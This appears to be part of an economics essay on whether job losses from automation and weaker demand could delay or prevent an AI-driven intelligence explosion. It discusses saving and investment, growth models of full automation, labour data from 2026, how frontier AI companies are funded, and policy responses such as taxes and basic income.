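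A company could also test whether small experiments are good enough by taking many ideas, some that worked in small models and some that didn't, and trying them at several larger sizes. If the ideas ranked in roughly the same order at each size, near-frontier experiments would be less important than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies. The final comparison would need a training run at the frontier, which only a few companies can afford.

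Researchers could also repeat Patel and Han's grid with larger models to see whether data or design gains more from scale. Patel and Han suggest a separate test of synthetic data, in which one model trains several times on a small, excellent collection of text and another trains on a larger synthetic collection made from it. To test directed technical change, a company could give a team of AI agents a fixed number of chips and ask only for methods that get more out of them. If the team kept finding large gains after the first easy ones, past reliance on growing compute would be weak evidence that an intelligence explosion needs more compute.

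## Does investment in AI depend on workers' wages?

If an intelligence explosion does need more compute, somebody has to keep paying for it. Ford argued that nobody would once machines had replaced workers and left them without wages to spend. *Robots Are Us* reached a similar conclusion on the grounds that workers with lower wages can't save enough to pay for new machines. Both arguments assume that the money invested in AI ultimately comes from workers, and that workers lose it before AI can do its own research.

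### Who would buy the output?

In an exchange with Ford on the forum LessWrong, a critic pointed out that machines use fuel, electricity and raw materials, so their owners would go on spending even if most people had no job. Ford replied that such purchases are not final demand. When General Motors buys steel, he argued, the steel adds nothing to national output until somebody buys the car, and only people buy end products. He added that firms invest only because they expect consumers to buy more later. The critic answered that total spending power matters, not the number of consumers, so a rich minority with huge numbers of machines could keep the economy going.

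Ford is right about steel and electricity that go into other products, which statisticians leave out of total demand to avoid counting them twice. But buying a machine that lasts for years counts as investment. When a company buys chips for a data centre, the purchase adds to demand that year and pays the people and firms that made the chips. If households spend $1 trillion less and companies invest $1 trillion more, total demand stays the same. Ford's better point is that companies have no reason to invest the extra trillion if they expect nobody to buy what it produces.

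In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers save 10 per cent of their income and the owners of capital save 40 per cent. Automation then cuts total wages from 60 to 10, and the owners receive the rest of the output.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 10 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 90 |
| Consumption | 78 | 63 |
| Saving | 22 | 37 |

Workers lose five-sixths of their income, but consumption falls by only about a fifth because the owners spend more than half of what they gain. If companies borrow and invest the extra savings, output stays at 100. The economy then makes fewer goods for households and more machines, which is very favourable for AI companies.

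Keynesian economists would object that saving does not automatically become investment. A person who decides not to buy something today hasn't ordered a machine instead. If companies expect weak sales and go on investing only 22, they can't sell everything they make. They then cut production, and so incomes, until saving falls to 22. Since people now save 37 per cent of all income, output has to fall to about 59.

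The same loss of wages can therefore lead to an investment boom or a deep slump, depending on what companies expect. A central bank can encourage investment by cutting interest rates, but it has little room to cut them further once they are close to zero, as American rates were from the end of 2008 to 2015. So the critic showed only that it is possible for demand to survive without wages.

### Who does the saving?

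If only wage earners saved, the same loss of wages would cut saving by five-sixths, from 6 to 1 in this example. Sachs and colleagues make this assumption in their model of robots, where only young workers save. They say that a shift from wages to profits would probably have no major effect in a model where one typical household lived forever.

In practice, owners of capital save a great deal. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel, cites research showing that the rich have historically saved a larger share of their income than the poor. Rich investors also tend to earn higher returns, partly because much of the new wealth from AI is in private companies whose shares ordinary people can't buy. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares. Some wages are invested in AI companies through pension funds, but most of the people who finance AI don't depend on the wages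 that AI threatens.

This makes it hard to combine the two versions of the unemployment argument. Demand slumps only if owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research that finds they do. But people who spend less of their income save more of it, so evidence for a shortage of demand weakens the case for a shortage of savings.

### Growth models in which wages hardly matter

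Economists have also modelled what happens when machines replace labour altogether, and growth usually continues in these models. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks of differing complexity. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) Machines take over increasingly complex tasks as technology improves. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks get, machines eventually do them all and wages collapse.

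In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation within 20 years and within five, growth becomes about ten times faster than on the present path. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes one of these scenarios, in which the economy settles at 18 per cent growth a year, enough to double output about every four years, while labour's share of income shrinks dramatically. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse at first, then recover as the economy accumulates enough capital to make human labour scarce again.

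Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any work if it has enough compute. A worker is then worth whatever it would cost to do the same work by computer. In the simplest case

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers together earn A × H. When Q equals H, they receive half of all income. When Q has grown to 99 times H, they receive 1 per cent, although output is now 50 times larger and nobody has taken a pay cut. Restrepo in fact finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI. The labour share goes to zero because everything else grows.

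Trammell explains that extra capital has always been worth less and less without extra workers, just as a third hammer is of little use to a person with two hands. Capital's share of income in rich countries has therefore stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent. Once robots can do the work, extra capital stays useful, and capital's share of income can rise towards 100 per cent. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* reports that every standard model of automation and growth gives the same result if automation goes far enough.

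This agreement offers limited reassurance, because the models assume away much of the dispute. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, a single household does all the work and owns all the capital, so whoever loses wages also gains income from capital, and firms always sell what they make. Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing, so nobody in the model has to decide whether to pay for it. These models show that an economy could keep growing without wages once machines do the work, but not that investors would keep investing in the years before then.

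Restrepo's model also poses a problem for proponents of an explosion. When AI does the science as well, technology improves only as fast as compute grows. The economy grows exponentially without human workers, but its output does not become infinite in finite time.

### Has mass job loss come first?

Ford expected simple automation to destroy jobs, and therefore demand, before anyone could build advanced machines. By the end of 2026, a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic estimated that AI led about a quarter of its research. American unemployment was 4 per cent at the time.

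The job market was weak, though. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected 90,000 new jobs that month, and that the Labor Department cut its September and October figures by 78,000 jobs. Unemployment still fell, as the labour force shrank by 178,000. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that job growth averaged 47,000 a month over three months. With almost no net immigration, most estimates suggest this is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Slow job growth in 2026 is therefore not in itself a sign that AI is taking jobs.

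Layoffs do not yet suggest a collapse either. American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, the most for that month since 2022, according to the *Challenger Report* from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026). But the total for the first eleven months, 692,510, was 41 per cent lower than in the same period a year earlier. Much of the fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92 per cent, but cuts by all other employers also fell by roughly a quarter.

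AI's part in these cuts is growing fast from a low level. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the same count, says employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts, more than 16 times as many as in October. The total for the year to date was 142,393, up 160 per cent on 2025. That is still fewer than one in a thousand American jobs, and a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. More importantly, most of the companies that cited AI in November were outside the technology industry.

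Companies can also save on wages by not hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effect may be showing up as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. This would matter for Ford's argument because people who never get a job have no more to spend than people who lose one, and the unemployment rate leaves out those who give up looking.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from the largest American payroll company. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself rather than helping people do it, and they remained when the researchers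 left out technology companies.

A year later, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment, even after adding people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. It compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in the exposed occupation without raising unemployment. Such a person probably earns and spends less, but still has a wage.

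In Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' survey, *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. If that forecast held for the whole American economy, there would be about 1.1 million fewer jobs, a noticeable loss but far smaller than the one Ford had in mind. The forecast may already be out of date. According to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the survey ran between November 2025 and January 2026, before most of 2026's advances.

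Job losses could still come quickly, since companies can install software faster than factory robots. In Citrini Research's scenario, American unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent by June 2028. To get there from 4 per cent, it would have to rise faster than in the financial crisis of 2008–09. Even then, lost wages would prevent an intelligence explosion only if the slump reached investors and cut off AI research before AI could do that research alone. So far AI has advanced much faster in the laboratories than in the rest of the economy.

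### Who pays for frontier AI?

Anthropic's revenue covered about 97 per cent of its operating costs in the third quarter of 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) describes a securities filing in which the company reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Most of the revenue comes from businesses, not households.

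The same filing shows how much the company relies on growth. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At the third-quarter rate, it would take 13 years to bring in that much revenue. Revenue grew by 47 per cent between the second quarter and the third, down from 144 per cent the quarter before. If it kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, two years would be enough, and at 10 per cent a quarter it would take between four and five. Much slower growth would therefore be enough to put such commitments in doubt, even if sales never fell.

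AI companies want to spend more than they earn, and investors supply the difference. Anthropic has issued convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares, and in October it filed to sell shares to the public. The largest technology companies pay for many of the data centres and chips, from their profits and increasingly from borrowing. Those profits are probably the most direct link between household spending and AI investment, because Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and advertisers cut back when people stop buying. OpenAI has also depended heavily on subscriptions from individuals.

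Governments pay for much less. In 2025 the American defence department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, an amount that Anthropic's customers now spend in about a day. Gulf states have invested much more through their sovereign wealth funds, but as shareholders who expect a return.

### How a slump would reach the laboratories

Businesses might spend more on AI in a recession to cut costs by replacing staff. American employers pay more than $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, AI does $100 of work for $30. At that price, replacing a tenth of the wage bill would bring AI suppliers about $360 billion a year, roughly five times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Savings from the layoffs that Ford feared would therefore fund spending on AI, at least for a while.

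However, AI developers might not receive that money. If several companies offer equally good systems, or customers can run a free model on their own computers, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. Employers would then keep most of what they saved on wages, or pass it on to their own customers, and developers would have little left for research. Mass job loss and a shortage of research money could then occur together.

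A fall in share prices is a more immediate danger, and it doesn't require any job losses. When the dot-com boom ended in 2000, the Nasdaq index of mainly technology shares lost more than three-quarters of its value in two and a half years. American telecoms companies cut their investment by about half, although Internet traffic kept growing. In a similar fall, AI companies that had counted on selling shares or borrowing would have to break or renegotiate their commitments, which would also hurt the suppliers relying on them. Companies with large profits from other businesses could keep investing for longer.

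Chips that companies have already bought would keep working. About 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old. If purchases fell by half, the total would therefore still grow by about 35 per cent the following year, compared with 230 per cent at the recent pace. If customers also used less AI, developers could move some of the idle chips to research. They would still have to pay for electricity and staff, but these cost much less than new data centres. Two years of reduced purchases, followed by a return to the earlier growth rate, would delay the build-up of computing power by roughly two years.

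### What governments could do

Ford's proposed remedy, quoted in the same LessWrong discussion, is to replace lost wages with a tax-funded income. In the invented economy, taking 30 from the owners and giving it to the workers relieves the shortage of demand without creating a shortage of savings. Consumption recovers from 63 to 72, and saving falls from 37 to 28, which is still more than the 22 that people saved before automation.

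Transfers also solve the problem in the model where only the young save. Sachs and colleagues have the government tax retired people's income from capital and pay young workers exactly the wages they have lost to robots. Saving then stays the same, and every generation gains from the better robots. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) study what happens when all income goes to the owners of capital. They too favour a basic income funded by taxation. Trammell recommends a highly progressive global tax on capital. It would have to be global because owners can move their wealth out of any one country that taxes it.

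In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example with many firms, the automation tax they recommend would halve the number of tasks that firms automate. This would support workers' spending but also halve the market for AI. Korinek and Suh likewise find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, though the economy would give up a growing share of its output. So the tax, which is the policy that deals most directly with excessive layoffs, might delay an intelligence explosion more than the layoffs would.

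American politicians were discussing much milder measures at the end of 2026. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Xinhua that the Democrats, who had just won control of Congress, would probably propose job incentives and more education and training. Retraining helps in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, but it doesn't remove the incentive to automate too much.

Voters who lose their jobs may call for restrictions on AI instead of compensation. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration were met. Unemployment could then hold AI back through elections, regardless of its effect on demand.

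Military rivalry could have the opposite effect. A government that feared falling behind another country could pay for AI research without expecting consumers to buy anything. In the Second World War the United States devoted more than a third of its output to the military while rationing consumer goods. Taking over AI investment would be expensive, since the largest American technology companies planned to invest about $800 billion in 2026, nearly as much as the country's whole defence budget. But a government that wanted only the research could spend much less, for instance by renting chips that a slump had left idle.

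### What would show the mechanism at work

A loss of wages could delay an intelligence explosion but probably couldn't prevent one. AI progress would stop permanently only if owners kept refusing to spend or invest their income and governments neither replaced the lost wages nor paid for the research. A slump of a few years is easier to imagine. It would delay an explosion that needed many more chips by about as long as the slump lasted, or longer if lenders stayed cautious, but would barely slow a software-only explosion already under way on existing chips.

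If Ford's mechanism were at work, employment would fall first in the occupations that AI can automate, and household spending would follow. Both also happen in Citrini Research's scenario, in which AI investment keeps rising, so they wouldn't be enough to confirm the mechanism. The decisive evidence would be that companies with falling sales cut their AI budgets instead of their staff, and that technology companies then cancelled chip orders because they expected too few customers. A crash in AI shares could also lead to cancelled orders while most people still had jobs, but the cause would be disappointed investors rather than lost wages. At the end of 2026 data centres were nearly full and their customers wanted more capacity.

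Inflation-adjusted interest rates would help to distinguish a shortage of demand from a shortage of savings. If people saved too little to pay for new machines, as in *Robots Are Us*, companies would compete for scarce funds and rates would rise. If owners saved more than companies wanted to invest, as Ford's argument implies, rates would fall. A boom in AI investment would also raise rates, so high rates would support *Robots Are Us* only if investment was falling.
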